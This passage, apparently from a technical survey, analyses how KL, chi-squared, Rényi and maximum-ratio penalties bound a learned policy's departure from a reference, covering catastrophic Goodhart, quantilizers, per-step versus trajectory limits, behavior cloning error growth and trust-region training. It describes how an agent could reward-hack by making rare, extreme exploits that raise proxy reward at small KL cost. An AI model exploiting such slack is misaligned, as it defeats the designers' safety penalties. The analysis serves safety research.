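With D = 1 and q = 0.000001, the cap is 0.014 at order 1.5, 0.0016 at order 2 and 0.00001 at order 10. For every order above 1, the cap shrinks as a power of q, while KL's cap shrinks only as 1/log(1/q).

jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, proposes using the order as a dial. With a penalty of order 1, the optimum is the exponential reweighting familiar from reverse KL. With infinite order, it is a quantilizer. Orders below 1 are of little use for safety. At order 0, the penalty vanishes for any policy that gives at least a trace of probability to everything the reference does, so the agent can maximize the proxy almost freely.

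High orders are hard to check from samples. The post estimates the infinite-order penalty from the largest ratio among sampled actions. If the learned policy takes a forbidden action with probability 0.0001, a batch of 1,000 samples has a 90 percent chance of missing it, and the estimate then won't reflect the problem. A quantilizer that actually samples from the reference and filters the results doesn't need this estimate, because the ratio is capped by construction.

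### What KL can promise about average reward

KL does limit changes in average reward, on one condition. Mroueh proves that if the reward under the reference has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², then

|average reward under learned − average reward under reference| ≤ √(2σ² × KL(learned || reference)).

With σ = 1, a KL of 2 nats can change the average by at most 2, and doubling that limit takes four times the KL. Earlier experiments had found that gains grow with the square root of KL, and Mroueh's proof explains why by showing that no algorithm can exceed that rate. If the tails are somewhat heavier, the limit includes an added term proportional to KL.

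The bound covers losses as well as gains. It also applies to the true reward if the true reward meets the same condition, but whether it does is hard to know in advance. A rare disaster with a huge loss makes the tail heavy or σ large.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what happens without the condition. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper writes the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than exp(−ax) for every positive a, so very large errors are rare but more likely than under any exponential distribution.

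The argument runs as follows.

1. Pick a high threshold t and a constant c. Raise the total probability of outcomes with a proxy reward above t to c/t, keep their relative proportions, and scale everything else down slightly.
2. These outcomes each score above t and together have probability c/t, so they add at least about c to the average proxy reward.
3. The reverse KL is at most about (c/t) × log(1/tail(t)), where tail(t) is the probability that the reference exceeds t. With a heavy tail, log(1/tail(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t rises.
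4. Since c can be any number, a policy can have as high an average proxy reward as it likes at as small a KL as it likes.
5. If true utility is light-tailed, a KL near zero forces its average to stay near the reference's. Practically all of the gain is therefore error.

Take a reference whose proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and let c = 10.

| Threshold t | Probability above t | Gain in average proxy reward | Reverse KL | Chi-squared | Maximum ratio |
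|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 nats | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 nats | 100 million | 10 trillion |

The same gain requires less KL divergence as the hack becomes rarer and more extreme. If the tail had been exp(−t), the KL for a gain of about 10 would have leveled off near 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, where the KL is an average over tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. This is an existence proof, and they say that what training finds depends on its dynamics. But they think the outcome is likely under a fixed KL cap, because an agent that is already hacking can raise its proxy reward further by making the hacks more severe in exchange for lower quality in its ordinary answers.

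If the proxy's error is instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and this result can fail without it. In one counterexample, true utility is normally distributed, and errors occur only on answers of middling quality. These errors are also normally distributed but vary more widely than utility does, so the highest proxy scores go almost entirely to middling answers with large errors.

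#### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues studied two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other called Starling, which has seven billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed for the Pythia model and for Starling on the Llama text. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

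Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that using it 1 percent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. Sampling only from the top one in 600,000 of the model's ordinary answers would produce the same KL divergence and raise the average reward far more.

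This is decent evidence that these two models didn't have the problem in 2024, though the search could have missed better sequences. It is weaker evidence about agents whose reward is something like profit, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward to a fixed range rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but a trading agent then gets the same reward for every loss past the clipping point, so it has no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing. Clipping also doesn't tighten the limits on a disaster's probability. One nat of reverse KL still allows a one-in-a-million event to happen 9.5 percent of the time. Reward models with light tails also still get hacked, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on true utility.

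#### Capping the ratio instead

One response is to cap the maximum ratio, which reaches 10 million or more in the table. Under a cap of M, the best policy for the proxy is a quantilizer. If the error is independent of true utility, the quantilizer never does worse than the reference on average, because an outcome with higher utility needs a smaller error to clear the threshold, but it may not do much better. Kwa and colleagues also study agents that select outcomes above a threshold. When the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true utility, average utility falls back to the reference's as the threshold rises. In this model, raising M therefore loses the gain over the reference but doesn't produce a catastrophe.

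Chi-squared also limits the gain in average reward if the proxy reward has finite variance under the reference. The gain is then at most √(chi-squared × variance). In the example the variance is 0.75, so a chi-squared limit of 1 caps the gain at 0.87.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for chi-squared on different grounds. They consider a model trained on a fixed set of human comparisons between the reference's answers. A reward learned from such data is accurate where the reference often goes and unreliable elsewhere, and chi-squared measures how much of that accuracy carries over:

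average error under learned ≤ √((1 + chi-squared) × mean squared error under reference).

If the typical (root-mean-square) error on the reference's answers is 0.1, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 3 from the reference has an average error of at most 0.2. KL gives no comparable bound.

Changing one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) makes it penalize chi-squared and reverse KL together. DPO is a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats β × log z as the reward implied by the policy, where z is the ratio learned/reference. The modified version replaces log z with z + log z. For rewards between 0 and R, z at the optimum is then at most on the order of 1 + R/β, while under KL alone it can reach about exp(R/β).

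In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million hack, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the hack's probability from 2.2 to 99.8 percent under reverse KL, but only from 0.0009 to 0.0018 percent under the mixed penalty. Although the two penalties aren't equally strict at the same β, under the mixed penalty the hack doesn't suddenly become likely at any value of β.

Huang and colleagues prove that their method competes with any policy that the data cover well, and that the number of comparisons it needs grows with 1 + chi-squared for that policy. The number DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy under consideration. The proof assumes that people's choices reflect the true reward, apart from random noise, so it covers errors from too little data but not harms that the people making the comparisons failed to notice. Laidlaw and colleagues also use chi-squared, but apply it to the states an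 agent visits.

Wu and colleagues give a general formula that explains why the measures differ so much. With f′ for the slope of f, the optimal policy under a penalty is

learned(a) = reference(a) × (the ratio at which f′ equals (R(a) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The slope is the price of raising the ratio a little further. For chi-squared the price rises in proportion to the ratio, and for reverse KL it rises only with the logarithm. For forward KL it is −1/ratio, which never gets above zero, so a large enough reward can buy any ratio at all. Total variation has a flat price for every ratio above 1 and so has the same weakness, although the formula itself doesn't cover it.

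They also study agents that keep collecting human comparisons as they learn. The total shortfall from the penalized optimum over T rounds grows only as log T for reverse KL, forward KL and the mixed chi-squared penalty, with a constant that depends on f. In theory, then, a designer can switch from KL to a stricter measure and keep the log T growth. Because the result concerns only the penalized objective, it doesn't bound the risk of disasters.

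### The price of a strict measure

Any formula that caps the probability of rare disasters also caps the probability of rare good actions. In jessicata's example, an AI can solve Sudoku, but not in the way a human would, so its imitation of a human almost always fills in the grid wrongly. If the imitation succeeds once in a billion attempts, a maximum ratio of 1,000 allows the agent to succeed at most once in a million. A weaker measure lets the agent solve the puzzle but doesn't ensure that it does so in a humanlike way.

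Making a one-in-a-million action nearly certain requires a maximum ratio of about a million, but that limit would also let an equally rare disaster become certain. A limit on reverse KL has the same problem at 13.8 nats. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* illustrates the trade-off with a model that imitates a good person. The model is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. A commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the model they sample from.

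A strict formula also takes more computation to apply. The simple way to sample from the top millionth of a model's answers is to draw about a million answers each time. Carey notes that in continuous action spaces, such as motor torques, a policy that always picks one exact action has no guarantee, because the reference gives any exact value zero probability. Such an agent has to keep some randomness for the ratio to be finite.

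All of these formulas treat a brilliant move and a disastrous one the same if the reference makes both equally rarely. A designer who wants the agent to make the brilliant move but not the disastrous one needs a reference that already makes the brilliant move fairly often.

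## Distance per step and distance over a whole trajectory

The caps in the previous section apply to whatever the designer compares. A limit on the distance between whole trajectories covers every event in an episode, including the final state of the world, because a trajectory contains every state along the way. A limit on the distance at each step covers only that step, and most training code measures distance one action or token at a time, so a designer has to know how those small distances add up.

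### The chain rule

As in the earlier account of behavior cloning, the environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio between two trajectory probabilities, leaving only the policies' action probabilities:

log(learned(trajectory)/reference(trajectory)) = sum over steps t of log(learned(a_t in s_t)/reference(a_t in s_t))

Here s_t is the state at step t and a_t is the action taken there. Averaging the left side over the learned policy's trajectories gives the reverse KL between trajectories. On the right, averaging one term over the actions that the learned policy might take in s_t gives the reverse KL between the two policies in that state. The remaining average is over the states that the learned policy reaches. This gives the chain rule:

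trajectory KL(learned || reference) = expected sum over t of KL(learned || reference) in s_t, with s_t reached by the learned policy

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, state the same identity for language models. If later tokens are not discounted, the KL between complete answers equals the expected sum of the per-token KLs. The identity also holds for forward KL, but with states that the reference reaches, because the states always come from the policy written first in the formula.

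In the valve example, the reverse KL is 0.036 nats per step. The expected number of steps up to and including the first opening is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... + 0.99^99, or 63.4, so the trajectory KL up to that point is 2.3 nats. (Counting all 100 steps gives 3.6 nats, but nothing after the first opening affects whether the site floods.) Comparing only the two outcomes, flooded and dry, gives 2.27 nats, so the difference in flood risk accounts for almost all of the 2.3 nats.

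A designer who limited trajectory KL to 1 nat would therefore have rejected this policy. But by the formula from the previous section, if the reference has a 1 percent probability of causing a flood, a limit of 1 nat still allows a probability of about 36 percent, and a limit of 0.1 nats allows about 8 percent.

The other measures accumulate differently. If a limit holds in every state, it implies the following limit over T steps.

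| Measure | Limit in every state | Limit over T steps | Example with 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | d | T × d | 0.0001 becomes 0.1 |
| KL, either direction | K | T × K | 0.001 nats becomes 1 nat |
| Chi-squared | X | (1 + X)^T − 1 | 0.01 becomes about 21,000 |
| Maximum ratio | M | M^T | 1.01 becomes about 21,000 |

The maximum ratio gave the strongest protection against rare disasters, but a per-step limit that looks tight can provide almost none of that protection over a long episode. If every step has the same limit, keeping the ratio for a whole 1,000-step trajectory below 2 requires keeping each step's ratio below about 1.0007.

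### Sum, average, discount and maximum

The sum of the per-step KLs equals the trajectory KL when the designer doesn't discount the steps and uses states visited by the learned policy. Otherwise, the two can differ.

The most common change to the total KL is to average it over length. A per-token KL of 0.01 nats looks negligible on a training chart, but it adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens. With a budget of 100 nats, the agent could make certain any behavior that has a probability of at least about 10^−43 under the reference. The average also falls when the agent pads its answer. If a 100-token answer has a total KL of 10 nats, the average is 0.1. Adding 900 tokens drawn exactly as the reference would draw them cuts the average to 0.01 but leaves the total unchanged.

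A limit on the total distance has a different problem because harmless differences add up. If the reference chooses between two harmless options with equal probability and the agent always chooses the same one, each such choice adds 0.69 nats. A 10,000-token answer can easily contain 144 of these choices, for a total of about 100 nats. A budget small enough to rule out a disaster may therefore leave little room for changes of style. A later section describes an experiment with a fixed KL budget per episode.

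When an agent uses tools, the turn is a level between the token and the trajectory, because the environment responds only to complete turns, such as a search query or a command. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the chain rule to show that capping each token's KL at δ allows a KL of up to L × δ per turn, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. A cap of 0.001 nats per token would allow up to 0.5 nats for a 500-token command, and up to 25 nats over 50 such turns.

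Discounting gives less weight to late departures. With γ = 0.99, a departure at step 500 counts less than 1 percent as much as the same departure at the start. That may be reasonable if late harms matter less, but a database deleted at step 500 is lost just as completely as one deleted at the start. Brown and colleagues include a discount in their general method but always set γ to 1 for language models.

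A maximum over states can reveal a departure that barely changes the sum over a trajectory. Suppose an alarm goes off in one episode in a million. The reference ignores it in one case out of 22,000, while the learned policy always ignores it. The reverse KL in the alarm state is 10 nats, but because the state is so rare, it adds only 0.00001 nats to the trajectory total. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar construction to prove that no limit on the total can bound the maximum. A limit on the maximum does bound the total, which is at most T times the maximum for a trajectory of T steps. But the maximum is hard to measure, because someone has to find the worst state and ordinary runs may never visit it.

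### Whose states count

The last reason the two distances can differ is that per-step differences may be measured in states the learned policy doesn't usually reach. This happens in behavior cloning, because its data come from the demonstrator.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell about the cost. Let ε be the learner's error rate in the demonstrator's states, meaning how often it picks a different action, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then over T steps,

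learner's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + T²ε.

The bound has one factor of T because the learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and another because a mistake can take it into states that the demonstrator never visited, where the training data provide no guidance and every remaining step may go wrong. The bound is tight, since the cost does grow with the square of T in some problems.

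Suppose a demonstrator never opens the valve and a clone opens it with probability 0.0001 at each of 100 steps. The clone averages only 0.01 wrong moves per episode. But opening the valve floods all the later steps, so if each flooded step adds a loss of 1, the clone's expected loss is about 0.5 per episode. The bound on this loss is T²ε = 1, where T is the number of steps and ε is the probability of error at each step.

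Ross and colleagues propose the DAgger algorithm to deal with this. In each round, the learner acts, the demonstrator records what they would have done in each state the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far. If ε is now the error rate in the learner's own states, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

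The improvement from T²ε to roughly Tε depends on u being small. A driver who drifts toward the edge of the road can steer back, so u is a few steps' worth of cost. For the valve, u is 100, because even a perfect operator can't drain the site, and the bound is again T²ε. Measuring errors in the states the learner visits helps it recover from reversible mistakes, but not from the irreversible ones that worry a safety designer most. DAgger also requires the learner to reach bad states during training so that the demonstrator can show how to recover from them.

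#### Comparing whole trajectories instead

The quadratic cost comes partly from counting errors per step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes behavior cloning with the usual logarithmic loss. It uses the Hellinger distance between whole trajectories, which is built from differences between the square roots of probabilities. The valve example shows why working with trajectories helps. The clone departs from the demonstrator at some point in only 1 percent of episodes, so if an episode's total cost can't exceed R, the expected cost of those departures is at most 1 percent of R, however long the episode is.

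For a deterministic demonstrator, Foster and colleagues show that the shortfall in expected reward is at most on the order of

R × log(number of candidate policies)/n,

where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. Episode length does not appear. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly with T, which earlier theory had promised only for methods like DAgger.

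This result requires that the demonstrator's policy be among the candidates, that the total reward have a limited range, and that the learner use the same parameters at every step. If the learner uses a separate rule for each step, another factor of T returns. Demonstrators who act partly at random are harder to copy. With up to 1 reward per step, quadratic dependence on length is then unavoidable in general, although it becomes linear when mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense above. Human demonstrators are usually not deterministic, so the harder case probably applies to them.

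Foster and colleagues trained agents to imitate a simulated walking robot and an agent playing the Atari game BeamRider, and varied the length of the episodes. With rewards scaled to a fixed total, longer episodes did not increase the gap between the imitators' reward and the demonstrators', and in the Atari game they slightly reduced it. Simpler experiments with language generation showed mostly the same pattern, with more exceptions. The demonstrators were themselves trained agents, and the results concern average reward, so the experiments offer little evidence about rare failures.

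### From small changes to different states

Other results come from reinforcement learning, where the aim is to keep each training update reliable. Like the training algorithms in the first section, these methods measure distance from the previous policy, or from the copy that generated the latest data, rather than from a fixed, trusted reference. The inequalities hold for any two policies, so a designer can reuse them with a trusted reference, but reliable updates are not evidence that an agent has stayed near trusted behavior. Brown and colleagues pursue both aims in one objective, with separate penalties for moving away from the previous policy and from the original model.

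These results bound how far the states can shift when the actions change only a little. Two policies can be run in parallel, with their random choices matched so that they agree as often as possible. If the total variation distance between their action distributions is at most d in every state, they choose differently at any step with probability at most d. The probability that they have diverged by the start of step t is then at most (t − 1)d, so their state distributions at that step differ by at most (t − 1)d in total variation.

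*SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for discounted occupancy. For any quantity between −1 and 1, the two policies' averages differ by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) × d. With γ = 0.99 and the valve operator's d of 0.0099, this limit is 1.96, and the largest possible difference is 2. A policy that differs by about one percentage point in each state can therefore spend nearly all its time in different states from the other policy.

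The bound on the shift in states grows more slowly when it is derived from KL. If each step's KL is at most δ nats, the chain rule limits the total KL before step t to (t − 1)δ. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by √(KL/2), then limits the shift in states to √((t − 1)δ/2). With δ = 0.0001, the shift at token 4,096 is at most about 0.45. Converting each token's KL to total variation before adding would give a bound of 29, which is uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1.

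#### Is the estimated improvement real?

A training algorithm uses data from the old policy to estimate how much a new policy would gain. The estimate relies on the states that the old policy visited, so it can be wrong if the new policy goes elsewhere. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* is the source of the standard guarantee, which Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, restate in this form:

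gain ≥ estimated gain − [2γA/(1 − γ)²] × (largest total variation in any state)²

A is the largest amount by which one action can raise or lower the expected future reward. Total variation is squared because the error arises only when both the actions and the states visited change. The penalty grows with the square of the horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps.

Qi and colleagues derive an undiscounted bound for language models, with T(T − 1) in place of the discount terms. Li, Liu and colleagues evaluate such bounds for an answer of 4,096 tokens, a maximum KL of 0.0001 nats per token and a reward between 0 and 1.

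| How the bound handles the shift in states | Growth with length | Possible error in the estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up total variation | T² | 1,677 |
| Adds up KL, then applies Pinsker's inequality | T^(3/2) | 35.0 |
| Uses a known total KL of 0.01 nats | T | 8.2 |
| Uses directly measured total variation | T | 4.1 |

The best bound is about 400 times smaller than the classical one, but it is still larger than the maximum reward. Linear growth also requires the total KL to stay at 0.01 nats as answers get longer. If every token reached the per-token limit, the total would be 0.41 nats and the third bound would be about 52, which is larger than the second bound. To bring the second bound below 0.1, the per-token limit would have to be about 0.0000003 nats.

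The change in outcomes alone is much easier to bound. A total KL of 0.01 nats limits the total variation between the distributions over complete answers to √(0.01/2), or 0.071, so the probability of any outcome can change by at most 7.1 percentage points. The trust-region bounds are larger because they limit the error in an estimate that adds up separate corrections for thousands of tokens.

### Experiments with long outputs

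The usual training rule, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each sampled token. Qi and colleagues argue that this ratio is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100 and triggers the clip, though less than 0.01 of the probability has moved. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19, but the ratio is about 0.81 and can avoid the clip. Their replacement rule blocks updates that move the policy further from the old one once the total variation or KL for that token exceeds a threshold.

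The first example is exactly the change the valve operator makes. Blocking this change for an ordinary word slows learning for no good reason, but allowing it for the valve raises the chance of a flood from 1 to 63 percent. A rule that improves training stability by tolerating large ratios on rare tokens may therefore be poor at keeping an agent away from rare actions.

To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. Methods without a limit collapsed, even at very low learning rates, while theirs reached nearly perfect scores. At most 0.5 percent of the updates caused the instability, mainly those that sharply cut the probability of a likely token in a wrong answer. Measuring distance from the old policy's recomputed probabilities, instead of from the probabilities used to generate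 the data, also led to collapse. The two can differ even with identical parameters because separate software generates the answers and computes the updates.

Li, Liu and colleagues respond to the same mismatch by discarding an entire answer from the update if any token's KL exceeds a threshold. This kept training stable for an eight-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, while ratio clipping did not. A limit on the average KL also worked. When the two limits were loosened, neither was enough alone, but using both worked. The threshold for the maximum KL was 0.05 nats, 500 times the value used for the table of bounds, so the theory can't explain the success. Li, Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that discarding an answer leaves the policies as far apart as before, and that long answers are more likely to contain a token that exceeds the limit.

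Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, observe that an early token affects everything after it. In their bound, the weight on a change at token t is proportional to T − t, the number of tokens still to come. Their method therefore sets a tighter threshold for early tokens and adds a running budget for the total change in the answer so far. If the early tokens have already changed a lot, the next one is allowed a smaller change.

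They compared the methods on three years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The scores are percentages correct, averaged over 16 attempts.

| Rule | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio clipping (GRPO) | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Same divergence limit for every token (Qi and colleagues) | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Discard by largest token KL (Li, Liu and colleagues) | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
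| Discard by average token KL (Li, Liu and colleagues) | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| Tighter early limits and a running budget (Mao and colleagues) | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

Randomly reassigning the same thresholds to different positions gave worse results, which supports the claim that order matters. Removing either the early limits or the running budget also lowered the score. These scores are each run's best on the test problems, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence. The collapse of the maximum-KL rule on the largest model is harder to dismiss, and it conflicts with the stable runs that Li, Liu and colleagues report on a smaller model.

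Of the ideas in this work, the running budget applies most directly to safety, because it tracks the accumulated departure that a per-step limit misses. It is less clear that tighter limits on early steps help. Opening the valve early floods more steps, but if any flood is a disaster, opening it at step 100 is as bad as opening it at step 1. If an agent deletes the backups with its last command, the error has no later steps to affect, but this schedule would give that command the loosest limit.

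## Whether similar actions lead to similar outcomes

A limit on the distance between two policies' whole trajectories also limits the distance between their outcomes. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, passing two random quantities through the same process cannot make them easier to tell apart. Here the quantities are the two policies' trajectories, and the process is the environment, which turns a trajectory into an outcome in the same way whichever policy produced it.

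For KL, the proof takes one line, because the chain rule can split the distance between trajectories and outcomes together in two ways:

KL(trajectory) + average KL(outcome, given the trajectory) = KL(outcome) + average KL(trajectory, given the outcome)

The second term on the left is zero because the same trajectory leads to the same distribution of outcomes under both policies. The last term can't be negative, so the KL between outcomes is at most the KL between trajectories. This is why the valve example gave 2.27 nats for the outcome and 2.30 for the trajectory. The extra 0.03 nats comes from the timing of the valve's opening, which only the trajectory records.

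The other probability-based distances satisfy the same inequality, which holds however chaotic or irreversible the environment is. It also applies to consequences after the episode ends, provided they depend on the agent only through what it did. But the environment has to be the same for both policies. If a supervisor watched the human demonstrator closely but leaves the agent alone, the same actions can lead to different results.

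### Small probabilities, large losses and many copies

The inequality limits changes in probability, but a small change in probability can still increase the expected loss by a very large amount. If the total variation distance between the trajectory distributions is at most d and the loss lies between 0 and B, the expected loss can rise by at most d × B. With d = 0.001 and a worst-case loss of $10 billion, the maximum increase is $10 million per episode.

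Developers also run many copies of the same agent. Suppose the reference causes a disaster in one episode in a million and the learned policy in one in a thousand. The reverse KL between the two outcome distributions is only 0.006 nats for a single episode. Across 1,000 independent copies, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for 1,000 copies of the reference. The KL adds up across independent copies as it does across steps, reaching 5.9 nats. To limit the KL of the whole deployment, a designer therefore has to divide the total limit by the number of episodes and apply the result to each one.

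Copies of one model may not fail independently. If 1,000 copies each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the expected number of disasters is one whether or not their failures are independent. But if they all fail in the same circumstances, the chance of any disaster could be as low as 0.1 percent, and all 1,000 disasters would then happen at once.

### Close in size, far apart in probability

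For steering angles or motor commands, "almost the same action" usually means a small numerical difference, which total variation and KL divergence don't measure. If two deterministic controllers' commands always differ by 0.01, they never take the same action, so their total variation is 1 and their KL is infinite in both directions. The data-processing inequality then gives no useful limit on how much their outcomes can differ, which depends on how the system responds to small errors.

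Take a system whose next state is x' = 1.1x + u, where x is the current state and u is the action. If an agent replays a recorded list of actions with a constant error of 0.01, its deviation after T steps is

0.01 × (1.1^T − 1)/0.1,

which is about 1,378 after 100 steps. In the system x' = 0.9x + u, the same error produces a deviation that settles at 0.1.

Adding random noise to both policies makes their probabilities comparable again. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the KL is 0.01²/(2 × 0.1²) = 0.005 nats per step, or 0.5 nats over 100 steps. The inequality now guarantees similar outcomes even in the unstable system, although the average final states are still 1,378 apart. The outcomes are similar only because the system amplifies the noise too, which gives each policy's final state a standard deviation of about 3,007 and makes the two distributions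 overlap heavily.

### Exponential errors in a stable system

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small errors can be harmful even when the system is naturally stable. They call a system stable if the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially with time, and they require this both when the system runs by itself and when the demonstrator controls it. The system and the demonstrator are also smooth and deterministic. The learner sees only demonstrations, doesn't know the system's dynamics and can't practice on the system.

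They construct a family of such problems in which a learner can reduce its action error in the demonstrator's states to a small ε, which shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Yet for any learning method that produces a "simple" policy, some problem in the family makes the expected extra cost at least proportional to

1.05^H × ε,

up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The multiplier is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. A simple policy is one that responds smoothly to the current state alone, with any random noise independent of the state. Because the theorem restricts only the form of the policy, it covers behavior cloning and also reinforcement learning from recorded data.

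The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. The state has two coordinates, and the relevant demonstrations never show a deviation in the first coordinate. Both systems return to rest without any control, one of them because the second coordinate counteracts the first. The demonstrator's visible actions cancel this effect, so the demonstrator relies on correcting deviations directly. That correction never appears in the data because the demonstrator never deviates. A learner that copies the visible actions also cancels the effect, but it has to guess the correction.

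No single guess works for both systems. With the constants used in the experiments, a response of a times the deviation multiplies the deviation at each step by

- 1.125 + a in the first system
- a − 0.969 in the second system.

The first demonstrator uses a = −1.125, which removes the deviation at once in the first system but more than doubles it at every step in the second. With the best compromise, a ≈ −0.08, the deviation still grows by 4.7 percent per step in both systems. The initial deviation comes from another part of the state space, where the demonstrator follows a curve that the learner can copy only approximately.

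This is consistent with the more favorable results of Ross and colleagues and of Foster and colleagues in the previous section, because those results count how often the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's. With continuous actions, a learner can come within 1/n of a smooth demonstrator after n examples and still almost never match an action exactly, so its error rate by their measure is about 100 percent.

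Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a four-dimensional version of the hard system, using 8,192 demonstrations and runs of up to 32 steps. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its deviation in actual runs grew. Random actions eventually led to less deviation than any learned policy, because the system recovers from them by itself. The experiment measured drift in only one direction, so this result doesn't justify acting at random. The researchers designed the system to be hard, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is. But it means a falling error on demonstration data isn't evidence that the agent is getting safer.

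### What prevents the growth

One remedy is a more complex policy, such as one that changes over time or acts at random. Suppose the system is either x' = 1.1x + u or x' = −1.1x + u, and the agent doesn't know which. Any fixed, smooth response makes small deviations grow in at least one of the two systems. An agent that alternates between u = −1.1x and u = 1.1x cancels the deviation within two steps, though the deviation may first grow by a factor of 2.2. Choosing between these two actions at random at each step also works eventually, with a small chance of a large deviation first.

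Modern robot-learning methods have some of this flexibility. Diffusion policies generate an action by gradually refining random noise, so their randomness can depend on the state. They did better than ordinary cloning on the hard system. Action chunking, in which the agent commits to several actions before observing the state again, did even better and avoided exponential growth.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why executing actions in chunks, or sequences chosen in advance, can limit errors. If the system is stable on its own, errors fade while a chunk runs, before the flawed policy can react to them and make them worse. With long enough chunks, the total squared error in a run is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, however long the run is. Predicting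 several actions but executing only the first gives no such protection. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate.

Chunking creates a safety risk because the agent can't respond to a person who steps in front of it halfway through a chunk. Chunking also depends on the system being stable by itself, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it is "not a silver bullet". Robot arms are often stable in this way because a fast low-level controller keeps the arm at the commanded position.

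If the system may be unstable by itself, no method can prevent the learner's extra cost from growing exponentially in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues construct high-dimensional problems where it grows like 2^H × ε, up to a ceiling, even for policies that remember the whole history. Avoiding this growth requires different demonstrations. If they are spread widely enough around the demonstrator's usual path, and the demonstrator can stabilize the system, the extra cost of ordinary behavior cloning grows only linearly with the number of steps.

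Zhang and colleagues produce this spread by adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions as the machine carries them out, while recording the actions the demonstrator intended. The data therefore include recoveries from small disturbances. They mix these runs with undisturbed ones, because training only on disturbed runs shifts the learner away from the normal path. On a simulated running robot, this worked about as well as methods like DAgger that repeatedly consult the demonstrator. The learner can't learn to recover from a flood this way, however, because even the demonstrator can't undo one.

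### Different actions, same result

The data-processing inequality works in one direction only. A large distance between trajectories doesn't imply a large distance between outcomes.

Suppose the reference is a delivery driver who takes the north road 999 times in 1,000 and the south road once, and both roads take equally long. An agent that always takes the south road has a reverse KL of log(1,000), or 6.9 nats. That is three times the distance of the valve operator who raised the chance of a flood to 63 percent, although every parcel still arrives on time. Many differences in wording are similarly harmless. "The valve is closed" and "the valve is shut" mean the same thing, but if the reference nearly always writes "closed", an agent that prefers "shut" adds to its distance every time it makes that choice.

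A trajectory limit is therefore sufficient for similar outcomes but not necessary, and harmless differences like these use up its budget.

### Evidence from language models

A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, so the problem of actions that are close but never equal doesn't arise. A different problem is that developers usually measure KL on prompts from the current training task, while the model will later receive many other prompts.

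*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a guarantee for an earlier task, provided the developer measures KL on that task's inputs:

change in average reward ≤ B × √(H × average KL per token/2)

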